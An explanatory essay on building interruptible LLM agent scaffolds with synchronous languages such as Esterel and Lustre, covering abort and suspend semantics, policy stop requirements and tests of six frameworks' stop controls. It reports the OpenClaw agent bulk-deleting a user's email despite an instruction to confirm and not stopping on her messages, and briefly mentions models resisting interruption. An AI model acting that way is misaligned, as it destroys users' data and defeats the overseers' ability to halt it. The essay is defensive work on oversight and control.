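# Synchronous reactive languages as a way to build interruptible LLM agent scaffolds

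## Synchronous programs and agent scaffolds

Synchronous reactive languages are programming languages for controllers, programs such as autopilots that must respond to every input from their surroundings as it arrives. French research groups designed the best known of them, Esterel, Lustre and Signal, in the 1980s. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers of both controllers and agents need a way to stop an activity that is already running. Esterel's language definition specifies what stopping means, while in agent software it mostly depends on the library the developer picked.

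### The loop around the model

A language model only produces text. Turning it into an agent takes a second program that builds a request for the model, extracts the actions from the reply, performs them and puts the results into the next request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program a harness, but it is also commonly called a scaffold.

Take an agent that tidies a mailbox. Its owner types "clear out the newsletters and decline the invitations I can't make", and the scaffold offers the model five tools: list, read, archive, delete and send. One trip around the loop goes like this:

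1. The scaffold sends the model the instruction, the conversation so far and a description of each tool.
2. The model returns some text and perhaps some tool calls, for example a delete call with the number of a message.
3. The scaffold decides whether each call may run, if necessary by asking the owner, and runs the ones it allows.
4. The scaffold adds the results to the conversation and goes back to the start.

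The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls or when the scaffold hits a limit (about 100 iterations in Joshi's harness). To delete something, the model outputs text that names the delete tool, and the scaffold does the deleting. Joshi calls the reply "a request, not a decision", and any reliable stop depends on this separation between the model's request and the scaffold's execution of it.

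Several things can happen at once in the loop, although it looks sequential. A single reply may contain a call to archive forty newsletters, another to delete old notifications and a third to send a refusal. Many scaffolds start such calls together, and they finish in any order. Some even start harmless read calls before the model's reply has fully arrived. An agent can also start other agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Research, where a lead agent assigns searches to subagents that work in parallel. A mailbox agent might do the same with one subagent per folder. So when the owner presses Stop, the scaffold could have half a reply, two running tools, an unanswered approval question and several subagents with tools of their own.

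An action that changes something outside the scaffold is called an effect. Archiving, deleting and sending a message are effects, but reading one is not. The owner can restore an archived message with a click but cannot take back a sent one. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the commit point as the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw an action by itself, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. A stop order can prevent the effect only if it arrives before the commit point.

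People now use agents to manage their email. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, warned readers against letting Claude send mail without their approval. In a better known case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, access to her own inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it to stop by instant message. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she ran to the computer instead. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" list, and the full inbox was too large for the instructions she had relied on in the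 trial.

Both of Yue's safeguards were text. The instruction to confirm was part of the conversation, and the stop orders were messages. As Joshi explains, a message sent while an agent is working may wait in a queue until the current job is over, or join the conversation on the agent's next loop. Even then it is only more text for the model, which may or may not act on it. It is unclear how OpenClaw handled Yue's messages internally, so this is a guess about her case. But it suggests an obvious fix, which is to make the stop order an input to the scaffold, called STOP here, that does not pass through the model.

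### Reactive systems, instants and signals

Once STOP is an input to an ordinary program, the problem resembles one that control engineers have had for decades. Berry (2000), in *The Esterel v5 Language Primer*, sorts programs by what sets their pace. A transformational program, such as a compiler, takes its input, computes a result and ends. An interactive program, such as an operating system, deals with its users continually but serves them when it can. A reactive program must keep up with the pace its environment sets, and process controllers are the standard example.

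Like other real systems, an agent mixes these kinds of program. A model call is transformational because it takes in text and returns text. The part of the scaffold that handles STOP, an approval click or a failed tool is reactive because these events can arrive at any time. Berry's list of uses for Esterel includes the supervision of complex systems, where a program or a person gathers information from many sources and acts on it, much as a scaffold does. Berry also says that reactive languages are a poor fit for interactive programming as a whole and useful only for the reactive parts, so Esterel would suit only part of an agent.

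A synchronous program runs as a series of instants, also called ticks. In each instant it reads its inputs, computes a reaction, emits its outputs and then waits for the next instant. Its parts communicate through signals, which are named events that are either present or absent in a given instant. A signal may also carry a value, such as the number of the message to delete. Signals are broadcast, so a STOP signal reaches every branch of the program in the same instant and cannot be queued behind other messages. *Tempo* (Dabrowski, 2026) explains that everything within an instant counts as simultaneous, so the order in which the processor runs the branches does not affect the result.

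In asynchronous code, where activities proceed at their own speeds, a program that has not received an approval cannot determine whether the approval is late or was never given. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) describes the move from an asynchronous to a synchronous model as adding the ability to react to something not happening. An Esterel program can take one action if the approval is present in the current instant and another if it is absent. This ability also lets programmers write contradictions, such as "emit the signal if it is absent", which the compiler has to catch.

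All of this depends on the synchrony hypothesis, the idealisation that a reaction takes no time. *Timetide* (2025) phrases it as the assumption that the system runs infinitely fast compared with its environment. No computer does, so *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) gives a practical version, in which a tick may count as instantaneous if it finishes before the next signals from the environment arrive. The bookkeeping in a mailbox scaffold should easily meet this condition, because noting an approval and choosing which call to start takes far less time than a person or a mail server takes to send the next signal. A model call that lasts twenty seconds is far too slow, so it would have to run outside the synchronous program and report back as a signal in a later instant.

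### ABRO

The "hello world" of Esterel is a program called ABRO. Its job is to emit the output O as soon as the inputs A and B have both arrived, and to start over whenever the input R arrives. Here is Berry's code, with comments added after the percent signs:

```
module ABRO:
input A, B, R;              % signals from outside
output O;                   % the only signal it can send
loop
  [ await A || await B ];   % two waits, side by side
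  emit O                    % same instant as the later arrival
each R                      % drop the work, begin afresh
end module
```

The double bar runs two activities in parallel, and the semicolon moves on to the next statement without using up any time. A short run looks like this:

| Instant | Present inputs | Output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | The program starts up |
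| 2 | A | none | B is still missing |
| 3 | B | O | The pair is complete |
| 4 | A | none | O has gone out, so the program waits for R |
| 5 | R | none | Restart |
| 6 | A | none | B is missing again |
| 7 | B, R | none | R wins, and the program restarts |
| 8 | A, B | O | Both arrive together |

At instant 7, B would have completed the pair, but R is present in the same instant, so the program does not emit O. In a scaffold, A could mean "the model has requested a deletion", B "the owner has approved it", O "delete the message" and R "forget it, start again". The approval and the change of mind then arrive together, and the program does not delete the message. In ordinary asynchronous code, the outcome could depend on which of the two events the program happened to process first. This is a real hazard in scaffolds. Joshi lists a late click on "Allow" among the ways a stop can go wrong, because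 the question is still on the screen and the click runs the step after all.

A programmer could get the same behaviour by drawing a state machine, a diagram with one node per situation and arrows for the inputs. In Berry's diagram, R appears eight times, compared with once in the body of the Esterel program. Adding a third input C to wait for gives the core of the diagram eight nodes, and with *n* such inputs it has 2ⁿ. In Esterel, the programmer only adds `|| await C`. The line with R doesn't change and still applies to everything above it.

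### Where the languages came from, and who uses them

Esterel grew out of a robot car project. In 1982 Jean-Paul Marmorat and Jean-Paul Rigault, two researchers at the École des Mines in Sophia-Antipolis, were building the car for a race organised by a microcomputer magazine. They found that existing languages did not let them write control algorithms the way they thought about them. They wanted a language with statements for delays and for preemption, which means stopping an activity from outside while it runs. Gérard Berry, who was then working on the mathematics of programming languages, set out to give their draft a precise meaning.

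Around the same time, Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs developed Lustre in Grenoble, and Paul le Guernic and Albert Benveniste developed Signal in Rennes. Esterel is imperative, so a program is a sequence of orders, such as "wait for this, then emit that." Lustre and Signal are dataflow languages, in which a program is closer to a set of equations. *The CoCompiler* (2025) explains that every variable in Lustre is a stream with a value for each point in time, and that no statement overwrites anything. To keep a running count of deleted messages, a programmer writes an equation that defines the count as its previous value plus the deletions in the current instant. A cap on deletions per hour would be natural to write in Lustre, while "wait for approval, then delete, unless STOP comes" is easier to read in Esterel. Berry wrote in 2000 that there was not yet a fully satisfactory way to unify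 the two styles.

Of the three, Lustre sees the most use today, mainly through SCADE, an industrial variant that aviation companies use. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) notes that the Scade compiler is formally qualified for use in safety-critical systems such as avionics and nuclear power plants. Ansys, which makes SCADE, credits the academic work on Esterel and Lustre for the language's rigorous definition, and was still adding features to the product line in 2026. Research on synchronous programming also continues. Dabrowski's Tempo rebuilds instants, signals and a form of preemption as a library in OCaml, a general-purpose language, and its sample controller takes an input named `stop`.

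### The other meaning of "synchronous"

The documentation of agent frameworks uses "synchronous" in a different sense, to describe a call that blocks the program until the operation it started returns. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) presents a Python framework that is synchronous in this sense. Its main function sends the user's message to the model, runs the tool calls in the reply one after another, returns the results to the model and repeats. Roman and Roman chose this design because it makes the control flow easy to follow and failed runs easy to debug, which seems a sensible trade-off for the scientific work they have in mind.

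Blocking calls, which make a program predictable by removing concurrency, have little to do with Esterel. The Esterel program ABRO waits for A and B concurrently and checks for R throughout. Berry thinks the main merit of synchronous languages is probably that they reconciled concurrency with determinism (the same inputs always give the same outputs).

The difference shows when somebody wants to stop the agent. Orchestral checks a variable, the interrupt flag, in its tool loop. If the owner sets the flag while the mailbox agent is in the middle of a bulk delete, the delete presumably continues until the program next checks the flag, unless the delete tool has its own check. Esterel programmers don't have to write these checks, because the language applies R to the whole body of the loop in every instant.

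### The question

Most of the larger frameworks run work concurrently in asynchronous code and add stopping as a separate feature. According to Khan, either the framework's runtime provides a cancel function or the developer relies on the host language's concurrency features. Khan tested the stop controls of six widely used frameworks and found that none did everything the controls' names imply. Joshi describes two ways a scaffold can check for a stop. It can check once per loop iteration, in which case a tool may still start after the stop request, or it can check before every tool start and model request, which closes that gap but requires more checks. As with the earlier state machine, where R appears in eight places, the programmer has to remember every one.

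Berry had a similar complaint about the concurrent languages of the 1980s, which gave "no fine control over life and death" of activities. Esterel was an answer to it. So suppose somebody wrote the scaffold of an LLM agent with these constructs, with STOP as an input signal. Would a stop order then always take effect? And could further training of the model undo the guarantee? Neither Berry nor Khan proposes this combination, and the step from flight controllers to mailbox agents is an inference. For it to work, six things have to be true:

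1. The constructs for ending and freezing an activity have an exact meaning, whatever the activity is doing at the time.
2. What an operator wants from STOP comes down to a condition on effects, namely that none passes its commit point afterwards, and every effect goes through the scaffold.
3. Slow model calls and tools can run outside the synchronous program without holding up its instants.
4. The model's unpredictable replies do not make the scaffold's response to STOP unpredictable.
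5. A verification tool can establish, for every possible sequence of inputs, that the scaffold starts no effect after STOP.
6. Training changes the model and leaves the scaffold alone, and the model cannot learn a way around it.

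## What abort, suspend and clock gating do

Suppose the mailbox agent has four messages to send, and the scaffold sends one per instant. In Esterel the whole job fits on a line:

```
emit M1; pause; emit M2; pause; emit M3; pause; emit M4
```

The `pause` statement stops the activity for the current instant and continues it in the next. M1 to M4 are commands to the mail tool. For now, emitting M3 counts as sending the third message, although real tools take longer than an instant and need separate machinery. The first of the six premises was that the constructs for ending and freezing an activity have an exact meaning, whatever the activity is doing. Even this small job can test that premise, because the choice of construct changes which messages go out.

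### Strong and weak abort

The strong form is `abort p when STOP`, where p stands for any block of code. Berry defines it with three rules:

1. p starts in the instant when the statement starts, even if STOP is present in that instant.
2. If p finishes before STOP arrives, the whole statement finishes at the same time.
3. If STOP arrives while p is still active, the statement ends in that instant and p does not run in it.

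The weak form, `weak abort p when STOP`, changes only the third rule. The statement still ends in the instant of STOP, but p runs one last time first. Here is the four-message job with STOP present in instant 3:

| Instant | Input | Job alone | `abort` | `weak abort` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | M1 | M1 | M1 |
| 2 | none | M2 | M2 | M2 |
| 3 | STOP | M3 | none | M3 |
| 4 | none | M4 | none | none |

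Weak abort lets the block send one more message than strong abort does, and that is the message the owner was trying to stop. Weak abort makes sense when the block has a final result to output, such as a count. Strong abort is the right choice when the block contains effects and the trigger is STOP.

Both strong and weak aborts accept a handler, written `when STOP do q`. After a strong abort, q starts in the instant of STOP instead of p. After a weak abort, p runs one last time in that instant, and then q starts in the same instant. A scaffold could use the handler to report "stopped after two messages" immediately. But q is outside the block that STOP ends, so that abort cannot stop an effect placed in the handler.

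### When STOP arrives in the first instant

Berry's first rule has an awkward consequence. If the operator presses Stop in the very instant when the job begins, the default form ignores it. Berry calls this default "delayed", and the keyword `immediate` turns it off. In the next table STOP is present in instant 1 and never again:

| Instant | `abort … when STOP` | `abort … when immediate STOP` | `weak abort … when immediate STOP` |
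|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (STOP) | M1 | none | M1 |
| 2 | M2 | none | none |
| 3 | M3 | none | none |
| 4 | M4 | none | none |

With the default form, the program receives the stop order, ignores it, and sends all four messages. The definition prescribes this behavior, so testing the compiler would not reveal it as a bug.

There are decent reasons for the default. Two consecutive immediate waits for the same signal would both end on a single occurrence of it, which programmers rarely want. A loop that restarts on every R, like the one in ABRO, can't use an immediate trigger because its body would start and finish in the same instant. A scaffold built on such a loop therefore needs a separate abort with an immediate trigger around the loop. A stop button that stays down until someone resets it would also help, but with the default form the first message would still be sent.

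Berry uses a speedometer to show how these choices interact. The program counts centimetres and reports the total every second, using an abort to end the count when the second arrives. Eventually a centimetre and a second arrive in the same instant. With the default forms throughout, the program loses that centimetre. With a weak abort, it counts the centimetre towards the old second, and with a strong abort and an immediate count, towards the new one. With a weak abort and an immediate count, it counts the centimetre twice. If the centimetre were a tool call from the model and the second were a restart of the job, the same mistakes would lose a call or run it twice.

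### Traps

An abort comes from outside the block. Esterel also lets a block end itself: `trap T in p end` declares an exit named T for the block `p`, and running `exit T` inside `p` ends the block. Berry's example is a car's speed regulator. One branch computes the speed, another adjusts the engine, and a third exits the trap if the speed exceeds a maximum, which ends all three branches and sets off an alarm. A scaffold might do the same when the agent exceeds its daily sending quota.

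An exit ends everything in the trap, but weakly. The other branches complete the current instant. Weak abort is in fact shorthand for a trap with two branches, one of which does the work while the other watches for the trigger:

```
trap T in
  p; exit T              % the work, then leave
||
  await STOP; exit T     % the watcher
end trap
```

Strong abort takes only one more ingredient, the `suspend` statement, which freezes a block for every instant in which a condition holds. Berry and Serrano (2013), in *Hop and HipHop*, build it this way for HipHop, a language for web programs that borrows Esterel's constructs. In Esterel notation it looks like this:

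```
trap T in
  suspend p when STOP; exit T
||
  await STOP; exit T
end trap
```

In the instant STOP occurs, it freezes the first branch and the second branch exits the trap, so p ends without running in that instant. The macro that Berry and Serrano print has no exit after the suspended block, so as written, a job that finished early would keep waiting for a STOP that may never come. Berry's expansion of weak abort has that exit, so its omission here is probably a mistake.

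The paper's example program resembles an agent more than a flight controller does. It is a music player that runs five components concurrently, including one that looks for random playlists, one that fetches artist information and one that updates the screen. The stop button triggers a single weak abort around all five. The weak abort lets the components run one last time in the instant of the stop, which is harmless in a music player but would let a mail sender send one more message.

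### How the semantics counts it out

*Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling* (Berry and Rieg, 2019) formally defines these statements using small integers called completion codes, an idea of Georges Gonthier's. Each running statement returns a code in every instant. Code 0 means that the statement has terminated, 1 that it is pausing until the next instant, 2 that it is leaving the nearest enclosing trap, 3 that it is leaving the next trap out, and so on. A parallel statement returns the largest code among its branches. A trap turns a 2 into a 0 and lowers any higher code by one.

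Below are the codes for the four-message job, first inside the plain trap (weak abort) and then with `suspend` added (strong abort):

| Instant | Work in plain trap | Work under `suspend` | Watcher | Largest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, code 1 | M1, code 1 | code 1 | 1, continue |
| 2 | M2, code 1 | M2, code 1 | code 1 | 1, continue |
| 3 (STOP) | M3, code 1 | none, code 1 | code 2 | 2, leave the trap |

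The parallel statement would return 2 whatever the work consisted of, whether four messages in a row or thirty branches with nested loops. Berry and Rieg also prove that whenever a statement returns a code other than 1, the empty statement is all that remains of it for the next instant. So in instant 4 the program contains no part of the job that could resume.

That is a very firm basis for the first premise. Berry (2002) laid out the chain of definitions in *The Constructive Semantics of Pure Esterel*, but the book remained a draft because it lacked the proofs. Berry and Rieg proved part of the chain in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, for the core language with signals that carry no values. They left a verified compiler for later work, so in 2019 users still had to trust the compiler to turn these definitions into running code correctly.

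### Why the outer abort wins

Berry (1993), in *Preemption in concurrent systems*, had already argued that the primitives for preemption should be fully independent of those for sequencing and concurrency, and that handling preemption accurately requires a model that includes time. Independence means that a programmer can wrap an abort around any block and put the result inside any other. The model needs time because rules like "p does not run in the instant of STOP" mean nothing in a language that has no instants. Esterel doesn't fully meet the ideal of independence. For instance, its repeating construct `every` has no weak form, which Berry admits is a gap.

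Independence also settles what happens when two aborts fire at once. Let the owner have a second button, SKIP, which drops the current batch of messages and moves on to the next:

```
abort
  abort
    <the four messages>
  when SKIP do
    emit NEXT
  end abort
when immediate STOP
```

If SKIP and STOP arrive together in instant 3, the outer abort keeps its whole body, including the inner abort, from running. The program therefore does not test SKIP or emit NEXT. Berry points out that this needs no special priority rule because it follows from the meaning of strong abort. A programmer who wants STOP to override everything makes its abort the outermost one.

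This depends on the outer abort being strong. If it is weak, the body runs one last time, and SKIP triggers the inner abort, so NEXT is emitted before everything ends. Traps behave in much the same way. If one branch exits an inner trap while another exits an outer one, the larger code takes precedence and the program exits through the outer trap, but every branch still completes the instant.

Nesting can also determine policy. Another of Berry's programs directs a runner who trains every morning and goes to hospital after a heart attack. If the trap for the heart attack is inside the `every Morning` loop, the runner runs again the next day, but if it is outside, the first heart attack ends the running for good. A scaffold designer faces the same choice about whether STOP ends today's job or the whole schedule.

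### Suspend, and a variant that keeps sending

Berry compares abort to typing Control-C in Unix, which kills a program, and suspend to Control-Z, which freezes it. Unlike Unix, Esterel checks in each instant whether to freeze the program. `suspend p when HOLD` starts p as usual, ignoring HOLD in the first instant unless `immediate` is added, as with abort. In each later instant, p keeps its state and does nothing if HOLD is present, and runs normally otherwise.

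An owner would probably prefer Pause and Resume buttons to a signal that someone has to keep present. Berry shows how to implement them using a small loop that runs in parallel with the frozen block. The loop waits for Pause, then emits HOLD in every instant until Resume arrives. The example wisely treats the two buttons as mutually exclusive inputs, because pressing both at once would switch the loop to its other state.

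A frozen block also doesn't read its inputs. If it is waiting for an approval and the owner clicks "Allow" while it is frozen, it misses the click and is still waiting when it resumes. Losing an approval this way is safe but annoying.

Esterel v7, the later version of the language aimed at circuit design, has a second kind of suspend called `weak suspend`. Berry's draft book on v7 introduces it for clock gating, a hardware technique for saving power. A circuit stores its state in registers, which take in new values when a clock signal ticks. Logic between the registers computes outputs from the stored state and the current inputs. Gating the clock keeps the registers from changing while this logic continues to compute. In a 2018 lecture, Berry called the technique critical for energy efficiency and set out to give it a clean formal meaning.

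Accordingly, a weakly suspended block holds its state and still computes its outputs. For the four-message job this is a disaster. Here HOLD is present in instants 3 and 4:

| Instant | HOLD | `suspend` | `weak suspend` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | M1 | M1 |
| 2 | absent | M2 | M2 |
| 3 | present | none | M3 |
| 4 | present | none | M3 |
| 5 | absent | M3 | M3 |
| 6 | absent | M4 | M4 |

In every gated instant, the block computes the step after M2 and emits M3 but does not record the step. As a result, M3 goes out three times. If the owner held the button for a hundred instants, it would go out a hundred and one times. In Berry's own example in the draft, the block can likewise emit an output repeatedly while the gate holds it at one step. A scaffold should therefore use the ordinary `suspend`, and anyone who proposes "clock gating" for an agent needs to specify which kind they mean.

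### Clocks in Lustre and Signal

In the dataflow languages, clocks are part of how a program describes its data. *SIGNAL V4*, the Signal reference manual by Besnard, Gautier and Le Guernic (2004), defines a signal as a sequence of values with a clock that specifies the instants at which the values are available. A signal in Signal is closer to a stream in Lustre than to Esterel's named events. In Lustre, the operator `when` makes a slower stream. If `c` is a Boolean stream, `x when c` has the values of `x` at the instants when `c` is true and no value at the others.

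In Lustre the four-message job could be a component, or node, that outputs the number of the message to send:

```
node sender(go: bool) returns (m: int);
let
  m = 1 -> pre m + 1;
tel
```

The arrow sets m to 1 in the first instant, and m increases by one in each later instant. Let c be true whenever HOLD is false. We can apply c to the node's input or to its output. `sender(go when c)` gives the node an input only when c is true, and a node runs only in the instants when its input has a value. `sender(go) when c` runs the node in every instant and discards the output while HOLD is true.

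Many designs also need an output in every instant, because other components read it. For these an engineer can attach an activation condition to the node. While the condition is false the node does not run, and its output usually keeps its last value. With HOLD true in instant 3, the three versions give:

| Instant | HOLD | `sender(go when c)` | `sender(go) when c` | Activation condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
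| 1 | false | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | false | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | true | no value | no value | 2 |
| 4 | false | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first version pauses and then sends message 3, as it would under Esterel's `suspend`. The manual for Heptagon, a research language in the Lustre family, describes the same behaviour, in which a component neither computes nor progresses outside its instants of activation. The second version loses message 3 because the node keeps counting during the freeze while its output is ignored. The third version holds the right state, but its output stays at 2 during the freeze. If the mail tool treats any number on that output as an order to send, it sends message 2 again.

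Esterel has a version of this last problem. A signal that carries a value keeps that value between emissions, but the signal is present only in the instant it is emitted. A tool that reads the value without checking for presence would repeat the last order during every freeze, so the order to perform an effect has to be an event.

Clocks are also limited as a way to implement STOP, because they can hold a component but cannot end it. If a gate never reopens, the result looks like an abort from outside, since no more messages go out. But the job is still waiting before message 3 and would continue from there if anybody opened the gate.

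### A block that aborts itself

So far the triggers have all come from outside the block. Now suppose a developer wants everything in a job to halt as soon as any step needs the owner's approval. Let the step signal this by emitting ASK. The obvious program puts a strong abort around the job with ASK as the trigger. Stripped down to one step, it is:

```
abort
  pause;
  emit ASK
when ASK
```

Nothing happens in the first instant. In the second instant, the abort starts checking for ASK. If ASK is present, the body doesn't run, so nothing emits ASK and it should be absent. If ASK is absent, the body runs and emits it, so it should be present. Neither case is consistent, so the Esterel compiler rejects the program. Berry gives essentially the same program as a standard example of a causality error.

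The paradox depends on ASK coming from inside the block. STOP is an input, and the environment fixes the status of every input before the reaction begins, so a strong abort on STOP avoids this problem as long as nothing inside the program emits STOP. A programmer should check that, because Berry mentions an anomaly in v5 that can let a submodule emit a signal it declares as an input. An operator can thus use a strong abort to stop a job at once, but a job that stops itself needs a weaker mechanism.

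Changing `abort` to `weak abort` makes the program acceptable. The body runs, emits ASK, and then ends. But every other branch in the job also runs one last time, so a message due in that instant goes out just as the scaffold asks the owner whether to continue. Triggering a strong abort with `pre(ASK)`, ASK's status in the previous instant, also removes the contradiction, but the message still goes out.

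What the developer wants is for the message to depend on ASK directly. Let RISKY be an input that marks a step as needing approval:

```
present RISKY then emit ASK end
||
present ASK else emit M3 end
```

The second branch is the guard, which sends the third message only if ASK is absent. With both branches inside a weak abort on ASK, a risky step ends the job and the message does not go out. But each effect then needs its own guard, which brings back the scattered checks that abort was meant to replace. A tidier design would have the job emit only requests, with a single guard outside it that turns a request into an order if ASK is absent.

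### Constructive causality

The compiler accepts the guarded program because it can work out the status of every signal step by step. At the start of an instant, only the inputs are known, and every other signal has the status "unknown". The compiler sets a signal to present once the program is certain to emit it, and to absent once no remaining statement could emit it. A test on an unknown signal has to wait. Once the signal's status is known, one branch may run and the other is ruled out.

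If RISKY is present, the first test succeeds and the program emits ASK, which makes ASK present. The second test then cannot take its `else` part, which contains the only statement that could emit M3, so M3 is absent. If RISKY is absent, the statement that emits ASK cannot run, so ASK is absent. The second test then takes its `else` part, and the program emits M3.

A program is constructive if the compiler can always finish this process. The self-aborting block isn't constructive, because a strong abort must check its trigger before it runs its body. In its second instant, the block amounts to "if ASK is absent, emit ASK". The check needs to know whether ASK is present, but the only statement that could determine that can't run until the check is done. A weak abort passes because its body doesn't have to wait for the check.

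It might seem enough to demand that each signal have exactly one consistent status. Mousavi (2010), in *Causality in the Semantics of Esterel*, sets out the definitions side by side. An assignment of statuses is logically coherent if the program executes at least one emission of every signal marked present and none of any signal marked absent. A program is logically reactive if it has at least one coherent assignment and logically deterministic if it has at most one. The self-aborting block has none. A program can also have too many, as with two reviewers who each approve if the other does:

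```
present OK1 then emit OK2 end
||
present OK2 then emit OK1 end
```

The two approvals can coherently be both absent or both present. If both are present, the job has its approvals even though neither reviewer had a reason to give one.

Constructiveness requires more than having exactly one coherent assignment of signal statuses. In "if OK is present, emit OK, otherwise emit OK", the only coherent status is present, but the compiler rejects the program because the emission would have to come before the test that leads to it. For the same reason, it rejects a guard placed before the request in a sequence, as in `present ASK else emit M3 end; emit ASK`. The only consistent outcome there is ASK present and M3 absent, but the guard's test would depend on a statement that comes after it.

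These rejections can annoy programmers, but they ensure the determinism that a stop mechanism needs. Berry and Rieg prove that under the constructive rules a program in a given state with given inputs has at most one reaction, and that this reaction determines whether each signal is emitted. A guard in such a program therefore can't send the message on one run and withhold it on another when the state and inputs are the same.

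How early a programmer learns about a violation depends on the implementation. The v5 compiler can analyse programs with circular signal dependencies and accept those that are constructive. Berry writes in his v7 draft that the newer version dropped this analysis because it did not scale well enough. An Esterel library for the general-purpose language Racket, documented in Racket's *Kernel Esterel Reference*, has an exception for non-constructive programs, so the programmer finds out while the program is running. That would be a bad time to find out in a scaffold, where several tools may already be at work. Berry recommends avoiding circular dependencies whenever possible. The guarded program has none, since RISKY decides ASK and ASK decides M3, and putting a strong abort on STOP around it doesn't add one.

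## What stopping an agent requires, and whether current frameworks do it

Strong abort determines exactly when a block of a program stops running. A user whose agent is deleting email wants to know whether another message will disappear after they click Stop. The two can differ because a program's effects can continue after it ends, and an effect can also fail to happen while the program is still running. People also use "interruptible" to mean that the model won't resist being stopped.

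### Three meanings of "interruptible"

In the first sense, an agent is interruptible if no effect passes its commit point after the stop. Suppose the owner presses Stop while the delete tool is preparing a request to the mail server. If something blocks the request, the agent has stopped in this sense, even if the tool runs for another minute.

In the second sense, stopping an agent means ending its computation, including model calls, tools and subagents. This matters because model calls cost money and a leftover subagent may keep reading private mail. But ending the computation doesn't guarantee that the agent has stopped in the first sense. If the agent has scheduled a message for five o'clock, the mail provider will send it even if the owner has killed every process on the computer by then.

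In the third sense, the model itself should have no tendency to avoid or resist being stopped. This is the subject of research on safe interruptibility and corrigibility. Khan points out that it complements the mechanical question, since even a perfectly obedient model causes an unwanted effect if the software around it lets the effect through. It also seems possible for a scaffold to stop a model that resists. A synchronous scaffold is mainly a proposal about the first sense.

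### What policy documents ask for

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. Their report on agents accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors.

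Most of this definition translates into Esterel. Pausing is `suspend`, stopping is `abort`, and redirecting is an abort whose handler starts a different job. Reversing has no counterpart, so a program can only compensate for an effect with a second one, if a suitable one exists.

Bengio and colleagues tell developers to build the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, as a system-level privilege. They also cite Singapore's media regulator, whose advice on OpenClaw recommends running the kill switch on a control plane separate from the agent. Making STOP an input to the scaffold is one way to follow that advice, provided the agent can't modify the scaffold.

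European law also has a stop requirement, though it doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had come out, and it covers quality management. A private mailbox agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applications might.

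Having to reach a "safe state" makes the task harder. Suppose the agent has cancelled the owner's flight and is about to book another. An immediate stop prevents further effects but leaves the owner without a seat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar problem in process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in sequence. An Esterel programmer could put the new booking in the abort's handler, but then the program would perform an effect after STOP. It seems cleaner to let STOP end everything and have the owner start any repair as a new job.

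Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Article 14 doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. Perez therefore treats stopping as mainly a legal and institutional problem. But Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and the results suggest that engineering work is needed too. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after filtering, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for it, while cases involving harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked the legal authority.

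### Four clauses and six frameworks

To test a stop, one needs a more exact requirement than "halt in a safe state". Khan provides four clauses, which apply to a run, meaning one execution of an agent's job:

- **B1, approval:** no gated effect of the run happens between the pause for approval and the decision.
- **B2, rejection:** a rejected effect never happens.
- **B3, resume:** each effect happens at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the job.
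- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller observes the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

All four clauses apply at the commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a stop as long as none of its results are committed. The clauses only forbid actions, so a scaffold that held every message forever would satisfy them all. B4 covers STOP. The other three matter because owners also rely on approval questions to hold an agent back.

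No framework formally specifies these clauses. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and practitioners' advice, and describes the failures as mismatches with what an operator would expect. It is up to each framework's maintainers to decide whether a given mismatch is a bug.

The tests use no language model. Each one is a tiny workflow of ordinary functions, in which an "effect" adds a line to a log. Before running it, Khan fixed what would count as a violation, such as a line appearing after the caller had observed the cancellation. The outcome is then a plain yes or no:

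| Framework | Neighbouring effect runs during approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes, if the tool runs on a thread | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs on a thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs on a thread | yes |
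| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs on a thread | no |
| CrewAI | has no approval gate before execution | not tested | yes | lands before the late timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first column of results shows what Khan calls the sibling leak. Suppose the mailbox agent asks for approval to send a refusal while another branch of the same step deletes old notifications. The framework pauses only the branch that asked, so the notifications are already gone when the owner decides the whole plan is wrong and clicks Reject. All five implementations with a gate before execution leaked this way. They represent four designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

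LangGraph can repeat effects because it resumes a job by running the paused node again from the top. If the node sent an email before it paused for an answer, the email goes out a second time. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour.

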